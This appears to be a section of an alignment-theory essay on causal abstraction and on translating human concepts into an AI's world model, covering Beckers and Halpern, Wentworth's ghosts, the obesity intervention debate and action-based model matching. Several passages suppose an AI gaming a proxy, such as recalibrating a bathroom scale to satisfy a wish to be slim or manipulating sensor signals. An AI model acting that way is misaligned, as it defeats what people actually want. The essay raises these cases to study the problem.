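Lorenz and Tull's definitions are more lenient. Their strong abstraction still requires every human-level intervention, but the modeller again chooses the AI-level interventions. Their constructive abstraction tests only interventions that set whole clusters. In the vault, both the object translation and the signal translation then pass, as they did under Xia and Bareinboim's cluster rule. So requiring every human-level intervention either rules out every translation or doesn't distinguish a diamond from a signal, depending on how much of the AI model one tests.

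### Human variables that overlap

Beckers and Halpern also give three examples that are not strong abstractions, and in each of them two human variables depend on the same AI-level variable.

One example is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. The AI model has a variable for each of the 10,000 pixels. The human model has only two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half, each between 0 and 5,000. Black pixels in the upper-left quarter add to both counts, so the counts can differ only because of the upper-right and lower-left quarters. Each of those quarters has 2,500 pixels, so the counts never differ by more than 2,500.

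The human-level intervention "upper count ← 3,000" leaves the left count alone, so an implementation has to fix the upper count at 3,000 and leave every value of the left count possible. Fixing the upper count means fixing all 5,000 upper pixels, since a single free pixel would let the count vary. This also fixes the upper-left quarter. If that quarter has 1,000 black pixels, the left count must lie between 1,000 and 3,500, which leaves only 2,501 of its 5,001 values possible. The same problem arises for every other value of the upper count and for interventions on the left count. Coverage therefore fails, because none of the 10,002 interventions that set one count alone has an implementation. Beckers and Halpern keep the human model by listing only interventions that set both counts at once.

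Consistency can fail even when coverage holds. In another of their examples, the AI model has three variables, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1 and each with its own background condition. The human model has two independent variables, and the translation is

τ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ or x₃, x₂ or x₃),

where "or" gives 1 if at least one of the values is 1. To picture this, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are lamps in two rooms, x₃ is a floodlight that shines into both, and the human variables record whether each room is light.

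All nine human-level interventions can be implemented. For instance, turning off the first lamp and the floodlight makes the first room dark, and the second room may still be light or dark. Turning off only the floodlight still allows any combination of light and dark rooms, so ω_τ maps this to doing nothing. But if the lamps are off and the floodlight is on, doing nothing leaves both rooms light, while turning off the floodlight makes both dark. The human model allows only one result for doing nothing. If each light is on with probability one half, independently of the others, turning off the floodlight raises the chance that both rooms are dark from 1/8 to 1/4.

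This translation, which counts a room as light if a lamp or a floodlight lights it, has no obvious flaw. Beckers and Halpern restore agreement by allowing only AI-level interventions that include turning off the floodlight. All nine human-level interventions can still be implemented, but doing nothing is no longer an allowed AI-level intervention, so the abstraction holds only if somebody has already turned the floodlight off.

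In the energy example, the shared variable is mass. An object with speed v, height h and mass m has kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. If v, h and m are all 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81. Doubling the mass doubles both energies, but setting the mass counts as doing nothing, so consistency fails.

Beckers and Halpern write that coverage fails here too, but it seems to hold under their own assumptions. Fixing the speed and the mass fixes the kinetic energy and leaves the potential energy open, since the height is free. But because this intervention changes the mass, it may also change the potential energy, which the human model predicts will stay the same. The repaired list therefore leaves only two human-level interventions, doing nothing and setting both energies, so the test doesn't cover speeding the object up without lifting it.

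Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, given some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. If they are right, this kind of overlap nearly always rules out a strong abstraction. Wentworth's review, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, calls the conjecture probably wrong. In the comments he proposes a counterexample in which the AI-level model holds some of its values in shuffled order, along with a variable that records the shuffle, so several human variables depend on the shuffle.

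Human concepts overlap a great deal. A friend's health and happiness both depend on the state of one body, so in a detailed AI model they would share many variables. If people required strong abstraction, an accurate AI model would probably fail that requirement for most of the things they care about. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026), a paper about learning causal structure from data, makes the related point that variables in real data often have no well-defined interventions, even if finer variables underneath them do.

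### Human variables that refer to nothing

The ghosts in Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* don't correspond to anything in the AI model, unlike pixel counts and energies. If the person's model has a variable for whether the ghosts are happy, a list of all settings has to include "ghosts ← happy". What follows from that setting depends on what else the person believes about ghosts. The two believers below, Anna and Boris, are invented for illustration, as is the wind's role.

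Anna thinks that the ghosts are happy exactly when incense is burning, and that their mood has no other effects. Her model has two variables, I for incense and G for happy ghosts, with G = I. Suppose the AI model has one variable for the incense and one for the wind, and neither affects the other. A translation that keeps I the same at both levels must define G as I, because the two must be equal whenever nobody intervenes, whatever the wind. Coverage then fails because no intervention in the AI model makes the ghosts unhappy while leaving open whether the incense is burning. The test therefore rejects an accurate AI model for lacking a separate variable for the mood of ghosts, which don't exist.

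If the list contained only what Anna can do (light the incense, put it out or do nothing), G = I would pass with the obvious intervention map, and an AI that adopted her values would value burning incense.

Boris thinks ghosts make the noise in his shutters. In his model, the ghosts' mood depends only on background conditions, and the shutters are quiet exactly when the ghosts are happy. In the AI's model, the air depends only on the weather, and the shutters are quiet exactly when the air is calm. The translation that turns calm air into happy ghosts passes the full test because the two models have the same structure. Each has nine interventions, which match one to one with the same results. Adding interventions can't rule out this translation, because the test already includes all of them. With this translation, the value Boris attached to the ghosts applies to the wind instead, so the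 AI might plant a row of trees to shelter his house.

A more detailed AI model makes such accidents more likely because it has more variables that might happen to fit. Even Anna's ghosts would have a counterpart if the AI model had a variable for smoke that is 1 exactly when incense burns, and making the ghosts happy would then mean filling the room with smoke.

Values about ghosts can matter even if there are no ghosts to be unhappy. Alignment researchers who discussed Wentworth's example came up with a harder version, in which a person's whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of her ancestors, including her reasons for being honest and for not murdering her relatives. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might not trust her first reaction, and she would want to think carefully, perhaps with help, about what to value instead. On this view, how to replace a concept that refers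 to nothing depends on the person's own standards for revising her beliefs, which a test of matching causal structure doesn't take into account.

Wentworth is more hopeful about general methods for matching models. He expects that one could work if it can return an error when nothing corresponds and doesn't return a wrong match. Strong abstraction does something like this for Anna, but the error is far too broad, since Anna's ghosts would also make the AI lose its translation of trees and friends. It returns no error for Boris.

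### Changing the human model

A modeller who wants to keep the full list can change the human model instead. In the pixel example, Beckers and Halpern replace the two counts with one, the number of black pixels in the upper and left halves taken together. This merged model is a strong abstraction, but merging is harmless only if nobody cares about the distinction it removes. An image with 2,500 black pixels in the upper right now has the same human-level state as one with 2,500 in the lower left, so a person can't express a preference for a dark strip along the top and a pale one down the side.

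The modeller can also drop a variable. If they delete the ghosts from Boris's model and let the shutters depend directly on a background condition, the AI model passes the test and the wind acquires no value. But if Boris's utility function depended only on the ghosts, the AI has nothing left to pursue on his behalf. The modeller also couldn't have learned from the test that the ghosts were the variable to delete, because the original model passed it.

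Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, keep all the variables and add a set of permitted combinations of their values to the model. Their main example is again cholesterol. An ordinary causal model can't sensibly contain LDL, HDL and their total, because it would have to predict what happens when someone sets LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. In a model with constraints, a state counts as a solution only if it satisfies both the equations and the constraints. Some variables need no equation of their own, because the constraints determine them.

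Interventions need more care when a model has constraints. Suppose the weather determines the temperature in Celsius, and a constraint ties Fahrenheit to Celsius. A patient gets heatstroke at 40 °C or more, and today it is 35 °C. If someone sets Fahrenheit to 104, the Celsius equation still gives 35 but the constraint requires 40, so there is no solution. Beckers and colleagues treat a claim about an intervention as true if it holds in every solution. Since there are none, it is true both that the patient is fine at 104 °F and that the patient has heatstroke. To get the sensible answer, the modeller must also delete the Celsius equation, so that only the constraint determines Celsius. Celsius then rises to 40 and the patient gets heatstroke.

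This would be dangerous in an AI that checks its plans against such a model, because every plan the constraints forbid would count as safe. Beckers and colleagues also define a kind of claim that is true only if it holds in at least one solution, and an AI would have to check both kinds.

The modeller also has to decide which variables to disconnect, and the choice changes the intervention. Beckers and colleagues describe a point in the plane by its horizontal and vertical coordinates and also by its distance and angle from the origin. Suppose the point is at (3, 4) and the modeller sets its horizontal coordinate to 4. The point moves to (4, 4) if its height stays the same, to about (4, 5.3) if its angle stays the same, and to (4, 3) if its distance stays the same. If the modeller disconnects all the other variables, the model doesn't determine where the point ends up. Beckers and colleagues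 call this an ambiguous intervention, a term from earlier work on cholesterol.

Constraints help little with the pixels. Requiring the two counts to differ by at most 2,500 removes the impossible pairs, such as 5,000 and 0, which make up a quarter of all pairs. "Upper count ← 3,000" then only has to leave open the 4,501 permitted left counts, from 500 to 5,000, but fixing the upper pixels allows only 2,501 of them. Of the 5,001 values for the upper count, only 0 and 5,000 gain an implementation, because every other value leaves a choice of which upper pixels are black.

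Treating G = I as a constraint rather than a causal law solves the problem in Anna's case, because unhappy ghosts and burning incense become an impossible combination that the AI model no longer has to implement. But "the ghosts are happy" is then just another name for "the incense is burning", as 104 °F is another name for 40 °C. Anna probably did not mean this.

Beckers and colleagues also show how to write an abstraction as a constraint, by putting both models into one and permitting only the combinations that τ matches up. They suggest treating disallowed interventions as having no solution, and add that a more systematic account of which interventions are meaningful would be useful. They say a modeller may disallow an intervention either because it isn't meaningful or because nobody can perform it. Setting the upper count to 5,000 and the left count to 0 has no solution because no picture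 has those counts. But turning off a floodlight that nobody can reach would still make the rooms darker, so a model that gave this intervention no solution would be wrong.

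## The dispute over whether obesity can be intervened on

Epidemiologists have argued since 2008 about whether an intervention that nobody can perform can still be meaningful, and their usual example is obesity. Nobody can change a person's weight alone, because eating less or exercising more also changes other things in the body. A person's causal model may still contain a variable for weight, in which case "Weight ← normal" would be on the list of all settings but not on the list of performable ones.

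### Treatments and attributes

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland defended the motto "no causation without manipulation", which he and Donald Rubin had coined. Zili Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* explains that the motto rests on a distinction between treatments and attributes. One can define and manipulate a treatment, such as a drug or a diet, independently of the person who gets it. An attribute, such as being a woman or being obese, is part of what the person is, and nobody can change it without changing other things about her. Holland counted only treatments as causes. On his view, a student may do well in an exam because her teacher coached her, but not because she is a woman.

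The motto is less strict than it sounds, because Holland required only that a cause could "in principle" be a treatment in an experiment, even if the experiment would be unethical or prohibitively expensive. He therefore allows more interventions than people can actually carry out, but he still excludes obesity. Dong thinks this excludes too much, because scientists routinely treat mass, chemical composition and physiological states as causes.

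### Three trials and a survey

Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman of Harvard's School of Public Health raised a narrower objection in 2008. In their thought experiment, as Mark Jones summarises it in *Paper 1* (2024), researchers run three randomised trials to find out how obesity affects mortality, so that a government can design a policy. The first trial assigns the treated group to mandatory exercise, the second to a diet and the third to both, while the control groups carry on as usual. In all three, the treated group ends up with a lower body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and fewer deaths, but the number of deaths avoided differs from trial to trial.

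Researchers then survey a whole population and report a single effect of obesity on mortality. Hernán and Taubman ask how a survey can seem to answer a question that three trials could not. They explain that the trials measured the effects of exercise and diet, whereas the survey compares obese people with everyone else without specifying how an obese person would become thinner.

Suppose that each one-point drop in body mass index prevents 3 deaths per 1,000 people, whatever causes the drop, and that exercise prevents another 5 by strengthening the heart.

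| Trial | Fall in index | Deaths prevented through weight | Deaths prevented in other ways | Total | Total per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Diet | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 4.25 |

Exercise and diet lower body mass index by the same amount, but exercise prevents nearly twice as many deaths. If lowering the index by two points is treated as one intervention with two implementations, no single prediction of deaths is right for both. The intervention lacks what epidemiologists call consistency, which requires different versions of a treatment to have nearly the same effect on the outcome. The agreement test requires essentially the same thing of different implementations.

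The survey's average hides the difference. Jones explains that reporting one number requires either assuming that every way of losing weight has the same effect, which is unlikely, or imagining a complicated intervention that changes the causes of weight in the proportions found among people who aren't obese, which nobody could carry out. In the invented example, if one in five people who aren't obese owe it to exercise and the rest to diet, the second approach gives 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.5 deaths prevented per point. If four in five owe it to exercise, the figure is 5. A government couldn't use either number to predict the effect of a diet programme.

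Some evidence suggests that exercise has benefits apart from weight loss. *Why exercise is an important component of risk reduction in obesity management* describes a diabetes prevention trial in which participants who met their exercise goals but not their weight-loss goals had a 44% lower risk of diabetes than the placebo group. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because people who keep up an exercise programme may be healthier in other ways. It also concerns diabetes rather than death.

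Hernán and Taubman conclude that research meant to inform policy may do better to study lifestyle behaviours that people can change. That would mean replacing "weight ← normal" in the list with diet and exercise.

### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, answers that Hernán and Taubman confuse a state with the means of producing it. In his framework, setting obesity to x is the smallest change that makes obesity equal to x, and it does not include changes to diet or exercise. In the invented example, losing two points therefore prevents 6 deaths in every row of the table, and the other 5 deaths prevented are an effect of exercise.

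Pearl made the argument earlier on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015). He insists there that so precise an intervention isn't undefined or vague just because humans can't carry it out. A causal model consists of functions, which determine what would happen.

Pearl imagines an experiment run by Lady Nature. She could raise the fat content of a muscle by 1%, without any of the changes people would have to make to get the same result, and then watch how the body responds. He thinks scientists already talk this way. For example, doctors discuss the effects of blood pressure without saying how the patient's pressure became high. He argues that by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, and it would be hard to see why anyone measures it.

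Pearl doesn't deny that the effects of diets matter. His framework can represent the effect of a diet, of exercise, or of a diet among people who end up at a given weight, as long as the model describes how weight is changed. He denies only that any of these is the effect of obesity. Another reason to want the effect of obesity itself is that it generalizes better to other populations. Similarly, researchers who vary cigarette advertising want to know what smoking does to the lungs, because this is likely to be much the same in another country, where people may respond differently to advertising.

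Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, considers what an infeasible intervention implies about feasible ones. Suppose a diet affects life expectancy only by changing cholesterol, and all effects are linear. If the diet changes cholesterol by a, and a unit change in cholesterol changes life expectancy by b, the diet changes life expectancy by ab. Researchers who learn that b is about zero can rule out every diet that works only through cholesterol, including diets nobody has invented yet.

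Pearl says that if a diet also works in other ways, b limits only the part of its effect that goes through cholesterol. When an intervention has a much larger effect than b allows, he infers that side effects must account for the rest. In the invented exercise trial, exercise prevents 11 deaths and weight loss explains 6 of them, so the other 5 must be prevented in some other way. The diabetes figure shows why this matters, because a doctor who judged exercise only by its effect on weight would have told those participants that it wasn't working.

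Pearl also describes indirect tests, using a model in which smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and an unobserved factor influences both who smokes and who gets cancer. Researchers cannot set the tar directly, but they can use survey data and the model to calculate its effect on cancer, combine that with the effect of smoking on tar, and so predict the effect of smoking. If they could randomise smoking and got a different answer, something in the model would be wrong. Pearl compares this to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from the path of Uranus.

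The test relies on smoking having no other route to cancer. Hernán and Taubman object that exercise does have another route to survival, so the same calculation would give the wrong answer for obesity. This doesn't refute Pearl, since a claim can be testable even if one test of it fails. But researchers need extra information to separate the effect of weight from the effects of what changed it.

### What counts as being at a given weight

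Hernán was not persuaded, and Pearl quotes him writing in 2016 that, since different interventions often give different estimates, it is unclear whether models like Pearl's are always scientifically meaningful. Dong thinks this objection treats two kinds of inconsistency as one. Two trials can disagree because their interventions had side effects, as in the table, or because the variable itself combines states with different effects, as total cholesterol does. Researchers may be able to remove the bias from side effects by subtracting the direct benefit of exercise or by adjusting for the heart's condition, but no such adjustment can give total cholesterol a single effect on heart disease.

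Dong says that which kind obesity belongs to depends on whether excess fat leads to disease in similar enough ways in different people, and that Hernán and Taubman's argument does not settle this.

Pearl's defence also leaves unclear which bodily change an intervention on body mass index would make. He concedes that the index is only a coarse proxy and that obesity would ideally be a list of many bodily factors, so his defence applies to that list rather than to the index. A man 1.75 metres tall with an index of 30 weighs about 92 kilograms and has to lose about 15 to reach 25. Losing 15 kilograms of fat and losing 15 kilograms of muscle both count as "index ← 25", but they are surely not equally good for him. Lady Nature could make either change without side effects, and "index ← 25" doesn't specify which. Pearl's reply explains why the choice between diet and exercise doesn't affect the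 meaning of the intervention, but it doesn't address the choice between losing fat and losing muscle.

It can also be unclear what an intervention should hold fixed. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2018 that a hypothetical intervention is well defined if the state of the universe and the laws of nature determine a unique outcome. He doubted that this covers a town's temperature, since a different temperature might also require different wind, air pressure and temperatures in neighbouring towns. Pearl replies that one should hold all of those fixed, change the temperature and see what happens.

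Changing one variable while holding all the others fixed can produce an impossible state. One of Pearl's examples is the gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and R is a constant. He says that people can set volume, amount and temperature independently, but not pressure, and that it still makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. That question makes sense in a model with only pressure and bumpiness, because there are many ways to raise the pressure. But in a model with all four gas variables, one cannot double the pressure and hold the rest fixed. One mole of gas at 300 kelvin in 25 litres has a pressure of about 100 kilopascals, and it cannot have a pressure of 200 at the same temperature and volume. Like Fahrenheit and Celsius, the four variables are tied by a constraint, so a modeller who wants to set the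 pressure has to say which of the others must change too.

So whether an intervention makes sense can depend on the other variables in the model, which is an argument against a blanket rule allowing or forbidding interventions on pressure or weight.

### Causes that no agent controls

Philosophers have their own version of the dispute. Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended an agency theory of causation in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). Its central idea is that people understand causes through their experience of achieving one thing by doing another. Menzies and Price compare causes to colours. On one familiar theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions, so the concept of red refers to a human response. They think the concept of a cause refers in a similar way to what agents can bring about.

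One might expect this theory to support the shortest list of interventions. Its obvious problem is that some causes are beyond anyone's control. Price's *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014) repeats an objection he and Menzies had considered, that an agency account can't make sense of the claim that the earth's revolution around the sun causes the seasons. Earthquakes are a similar case, since friction between continental plates causes them and no one can move a plate.

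Menzies and Price answered that an agent can bring about one thing by means of another because of intrinsic, noncausal features of the situation, and that people can extend the word "cause" to uncontrollable situations that share those features. Seismologists cannot move tectonic plates, for example, but they can manipulate models of them. The philosopher James Woodward objects that small models often leave out processes that matter at full scale. Knowing that a simulation resembles the earthquake in the right way requires knowing that the same causes operate in both, and causation is what Menzies and Price set out to explain.

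Pearl does not need such an answer. On the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he says economists of an earlier generation would have written "damage = f(earthquake intensity, other factors)" without hesitation, while researchers who insist on manipulation would spend weeks debating whether earthquakes have "treatment assignments". The equation already gives the damage a stronger earthquake would cause. Pearl's framework takes such equations as given, while the agency theory gives an account of how people could have arrived at them.

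The agency theory suggests a list of interventions somewhere between the performable list and all settings. It starts with interventions that people carry out and adds others that resemble them closely enough, which could include "earthquake ← none" and "weight ← normal". The list depends on the agents, since beings with other abilities would start from different interventions. Menzies and Price faced the objection that their theory makes causation too dependent on human beings, and Price still accepts a kind of subjectivity. He now describes the theory as an explanation of why creatures in our situation think in causal terms, rather than as an account of what causation is. Such a human-centered theory may suit a translation of human values better than it suits physics, because the translation is supposed to preserve human concepts.

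### Whether weight belongs on the list

A small example shows what each side would gain and lose. Suppose the human model has three binary variables. E is 1 if a person exercises, W is 1 if she is slim, and S is 1 if she survives the next twenty years. Exercise makes people slim, so W = E. Either exercise or slimness is enough for survival, so S = E or W. The finer model keeps E and S but replaces W with B, which is 1 if her body is slim, and R, which is 1 if her bathroom scale shows a healthy weight. Its equations are B = E, R = B, and S = E or B.

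One translation takes the value of W from the body, and another takes it from the scale. If people can only choose whether to exercise, both translations pass the test for causal abstraction, because E ← e makes every variable equal to e at both levels. Hernán and Taubman's advice would limit the allowed interventions to these choices about exercise.

If W ← 1 is on the list, as Pearl would have it, the translation determines what counts as setting W. Under the scale translation, tampering with the scale counts as becoming slim. For a woman who doesn't exercise, the human model then predicts survival but the finer model predicts death, because tampering with the scale doesn't change her body, so the scale translation fails. The body translation passes on all 81 interventions in the finer model, so it is a strong abstraction. The full list works better here than in the vault, where it excluded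 every acceptable translation. The difference is that the vault's wire carried the diamond's effect to the screen, whereas nothing depends on the bathroom scale.

An AI that translated "slim" as a low reading on its owner's scale could satisfy her wish to be slim by recalibrating the scale.

Nobody has to perform W ← 1 to run the test, which is a calculation on two models. But if nobody can perform it, people have less chance to find out that their model is wrong about it. Suppose slimness does nothing for survival, so the finer model has S = E, while the human model still has S = E or W. With only exercise on the list, the body translation passes and the mistake is harmless. With W ← 1 on the list, the body translation fails for the woman who is slim but doesn't exercise. "Slim" plainly refers to her body, but with the longer list that reading is ruled out because of a mistaken belief about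 health.

How the intervention is specified also matters. If exercise is a variable in the human model, different ways of losing weight are different combinations of settings, with "slim through exercise" as E ← 1 and "slim without exercise" as E ← 0 together with W ← 1. If the model has only weight and survival, both become the same intervention, W ← 1, with two results, and Hernán and Taubman's objection applies in full. Pearl likewise says that a model can handle particular means of intervention only if it describes them.

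Even this does not work well for some human variables. Dong criticises Pearl for treating race like a biological attribute. People disagree about whether race is a matter of genes, upbringing, ancestry or some mixture, so an ideal intervention on a girl's race might change her genes, her childhood or her grandparents. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagines a society in which two racial groups are alike in everything else that could affect wages, and argues that race must then cause any gap in pay. Dong replies that a concept of race simple enough to fit that society may no longer be the one people were asking about. Many things people value, such as dignity or a good childhood, are probably more like race than like body fat. Before "dignity ← preserved" can go on a list of interventions, someone has to say which changes to a person's life would count as preserving her dignity, and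 a simpler definition may leave out part of what she cared about.

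## Matching two world models through an agent's own actions

An agent that replaces its world model with a better one keeps the same body, so "step left" refers to the same action in both models. People are also much less likely to disagree about what counts as a step to the left than about what counts as preserving someone's dignity. Several researchers have therefore proposed comparing world models one action at a time. The allowed interventions are then the actions the agent can take, the intervention map ω sends each action to itself, and coverage is automatic.

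### One transition table per action

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an early version of the problem, in which an agent upgrades its own model. Suppose the agent learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, so the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent whose goal concerns only its own sensor readings never faces one, but he rejects that solution because builders care about the world outside, and an agent may manipulate any signal used as a proxy for it.

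His models are finite and run in discrete steps. At each step the agent performs an action, the model moves to a new hidden state with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the state. A model consists of a transition table Tˣ for each action x and a table A that gives the probability of each reading in each state. The translation φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the agent assigns the new state the average value of the old states under that distribution.

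If T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new models' tables for action x, an exact match would require φT₁ˣ = T₀ˣφ for every x. This is the agreement test applied to every starting state.

Exact matches are rare, so de Blanc looks for the best approximate one. He adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones (he writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse) and wants each model to be able to simulate the other. To predict a move in the new model, one translates the state into the old model, makes the move there and translates back. He chooses φ and ψ together to minimise

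Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D adds up, over all starting states, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. (His printed formula puts both maps around the sensor tables too, which their dimensions don't allow, so the last two terms follow his verbal description.)

In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it stays put if it walks into an end wall, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

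No translation matches the two corridors exactly. Moving left changes nothing only at the left end of each corridor, so the new left end must translate to the old left end. The right ends must match for the same reason. The fourth new place would then have to translate to the old right end, because it is three moves right of the left end, and also to the old third place, because it is one move left of the right end.

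De Blanc's program searched from random starting points, and its best result in ten runs matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, the second place with the second, and the fourth with the third. The middle place becomes the second or the third with a probability of about one half each. The fit is rough. Moving right from the middle of the new corridor always leads to the fourth place, but the prediction through the old model gives this only a 36% chance, and that one error adds about 1.02 to the total. The match still preserves the goal, because the right end has value 1 and every other place has value 0.

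De Blanc treats the actions and sensors as fixed features of the agent's body and leaves open what to do if someone replaces them. Transferring values from a person to an AI raises that question because the two have different actions and sensors.

### A loose model that carries the reward

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy discussed transferring values from a person to an AI in a review of Wentworth's essay on the pointers problem. She thinks the essay neglects that people learn. If a person has a fixed world model at all, Kosoy says, it is best seen as a prior, meaning the probabilities the person gives to possible models before seeing the evidence. The person's values then have to make sense in every one of those models.

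Kosoy's sketch starts with an "ontological model", a decision process with hidden states, actions and observations, much like de Blanc's, that assigns a reward to each state. She deliberately leaves it underspecified, so for each state and action it gives a set of probability distributions over the next state rather than a single one. (The set is closed and convex, meaning it contains its own limits and every mixture of its members.) Each hypothesis in the prior is a more detailed process with a map from its states to those of the ontological model. The map must take the starting state to the starting state and commute with the transitions, which means passing the agreement test for every action. Each detailed state has the same reward as the state it maps to.

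In an invented example, a gardener cares whether her tree is alive. In her ontological model, a watered tree survives the year with a probability between 0.5 and 1. One hypothesis adds a fungus she has never heard of, and under it a watered tree survives with probability 0.95 if it is healthy and 0.6 if it is infected. Both numbers lie in her range, so the hypothesis passes, and healthy and infected trees both count as alive. If she had insisted on exactly 0.9, this hypothesis would have failed, much as total cholesterol failed because one total had two different effects. A hypothesis under which watered, infected trees survive with probability 0.2 fails with either the range or the exact value. A single probability can't equal a range, so "commute" presumably means here that the detailed model's probability falls inside the range.

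However, wider ranges let more hypotheses pass, so the test does less to settle which states deserve the reward. Another limitation is that the ontological model never changes. If watering in fact kills most infected trees, an AI with the gardener's prior can never come to believe it, and if a person's ontological model includes the moods of ghosts, those moods can never be removed from it.

Kosoy wants the AI to adopt the person's prior as well as her values, a point she credits to the alignment researcher Abram Demski. The person should be able to see running the AI as a rational choice by her own standards. An AI with her exact utility function could still make plans she had reason to distrust if, for example, it believed that the moon was made of blue cheese and she didn't trust that belief. If she does trust what machine learning has taught the AI, an AI that started from her prior would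 trust it too, so using her prior loses nothing. People's actual beliefs are often too muddled to transfer, and Demski means the prior they would endorse on reflection.

An AI can infer a person's values from her behaviour only if she acts nearly as well as her prior allows, and then an AI with the same prior has little room to do better. Kosoy answers that the AI acts and observes through different channels. Kosoy counts a programmable computer as part of this equipment, and access to one in effect gives the AI a richer set of hypotheses, so the AI can be smarter as well as better equipped. In this account, the AI shares the person's values and prior but has a different list of actions. Kosoy doesn't spell out how a model stated in terms of the person's actions constrains what happens when the AI uses its own actions.

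### Causal structure from available actions

Some researchers go further and define causal structure itself by the available actions, a formal approach related to Menzies and Price's agency theory of causation.

In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, Cohen (2022) treats an action as a function from world states to world states, given by the change that results when an agent runs a certain policy. A process then follows and produces an outcome. In his running example, a robot arranges dominoes, pushes one and waits. A simplified model is accurate if it passes the agreement test for every action and also predicts the outcome correctly. If the robot removes the third of five dominoes and pushes the first, the model must predict that the last two stay standing.

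Cohen says this completely removes the ambiguity about total cholesterol. His list contains only particular changes to a particular body, each with a definite result, so "total ← 240" isn't on it. He concedes that the approach is impractical for most scientific work.

He also defines mechanisms by actions. In a row of dominoes, whether the first falls predicts whether the third does, unless the robot removes the second. The link between the second and the third counts as a mechanism because it holds under more of the robot's actions, such as removing other dominoes, putting up barriers elsewhere or pushing a different domino from the same side. A robot that could never reach the second domino would have little reason to treat the two links differently.

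Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, accept that causal direction depends on what an agent can do. They start from a set of elementary actions and say that X causes Y if every action in the set changes either X or the relation between X and Y, but not both.

One of their examples is an urn with red and blue balls. A player can turn a red ball into a blue one or back, and can add or remove red balls. Adding a red ball leaves the number of blue balls alone, while converting a ball changes both numbers and keeps their total the same, so the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead, the causal arrow would point the other way. If the player could add either colour, there would be no arrow, because the definition would fit neither direction. In a longer chain of ball types, where each type converts into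 the next, every arrow reverses if the player can add and remove balls at the other end of the chain instead.

In another example, a person and an AI can change different variables. X₁ determines Y₁, Y₂ determines X₂, and both the person and the AI look only at the average of the Xs and the average of the Ys. The person can change only X₁ and Y₁. She finds that raising X₁ by 2 raises both averages by 1, while raising Y₁ raises only the Y average, so she concludes that the X average causes the Y average. The AI can change only X₂ and Y₂, and its own experiments would lead it to the reverse conclusion. If she cares about the Y average and the AI works from her model, it may raise X₂ by 2, which raises the X average by 1 but leaves the Y average unchanged.

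*What is causal about causal models and representations?* notes that this definition requires at least one action for every variable. If researchers in a trial can assign a treatment but can't alter the patients' background or the way the treatment works on them, they can't validate a causal graph of background, treatment and outcome, even if the graph is correct. The requirement is hard to meet for a human model with many variables that nobody can act on.

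### What a set of actions can reveal

The available actions also limit how much of a hidden causal model a learner can discover. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, consider a learner that sees pairs of observations from before and after an intervention but doesn't know which hidden variables the intervention targeted. They assume, among other things, that observations depend smoothly and reversibly on the hidden variables, and that the causal graph captures every statistical independence among them. They prove that the learner can recover the model up to an abstraction, and that the set of possible interventions determines how coarse this abstraction is.

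Their example has five variables and three possible interventions, which target variable 3 alone, 3 and 4 together, or 4 and 5 together. The first two can't affect variables 1, 2 or 5, even indirectly, and the last can't affect 1 or 2. Variables that can be affected by the same interventions share a block, so the learner recovers a model with three blocks, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Variable 5 gets its own block although no intervention targets it alone. If variable 3 takes real values, a second theorem lets the learner recover it too, but not its causal relation to 4.

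By the same rule, a diamond's atoms, the camera wire and the screen would form one block for owners who can only carry the diamond in and out. An AI that could also tamper with the wire and the screen could separate all three, but it still couldn't tell from its finer model which one the owners had in mind.

To compare two sets of transition tables, someone must first get hold of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the tables can be worked out from a capable agent's behaviour alone. The agent lives in a finite environment that it fully observes, and it pursues goals made of up to n steps in sequence. Its failure rate δ is defined so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, an observer can estimate P with an error of at most

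√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer does this by offering the agent either-or goals and noting which option it chooses, since the choice is evidence of which option is more likely to succeed. For example, even if the agent is only half as successful as the best possible agent at goals of up to 101 steps, the observer can estimate a probability of one half to within 0.1. The bound is useless at n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the probabilities if it pursues only immediate results, because it doesn't need to know them.

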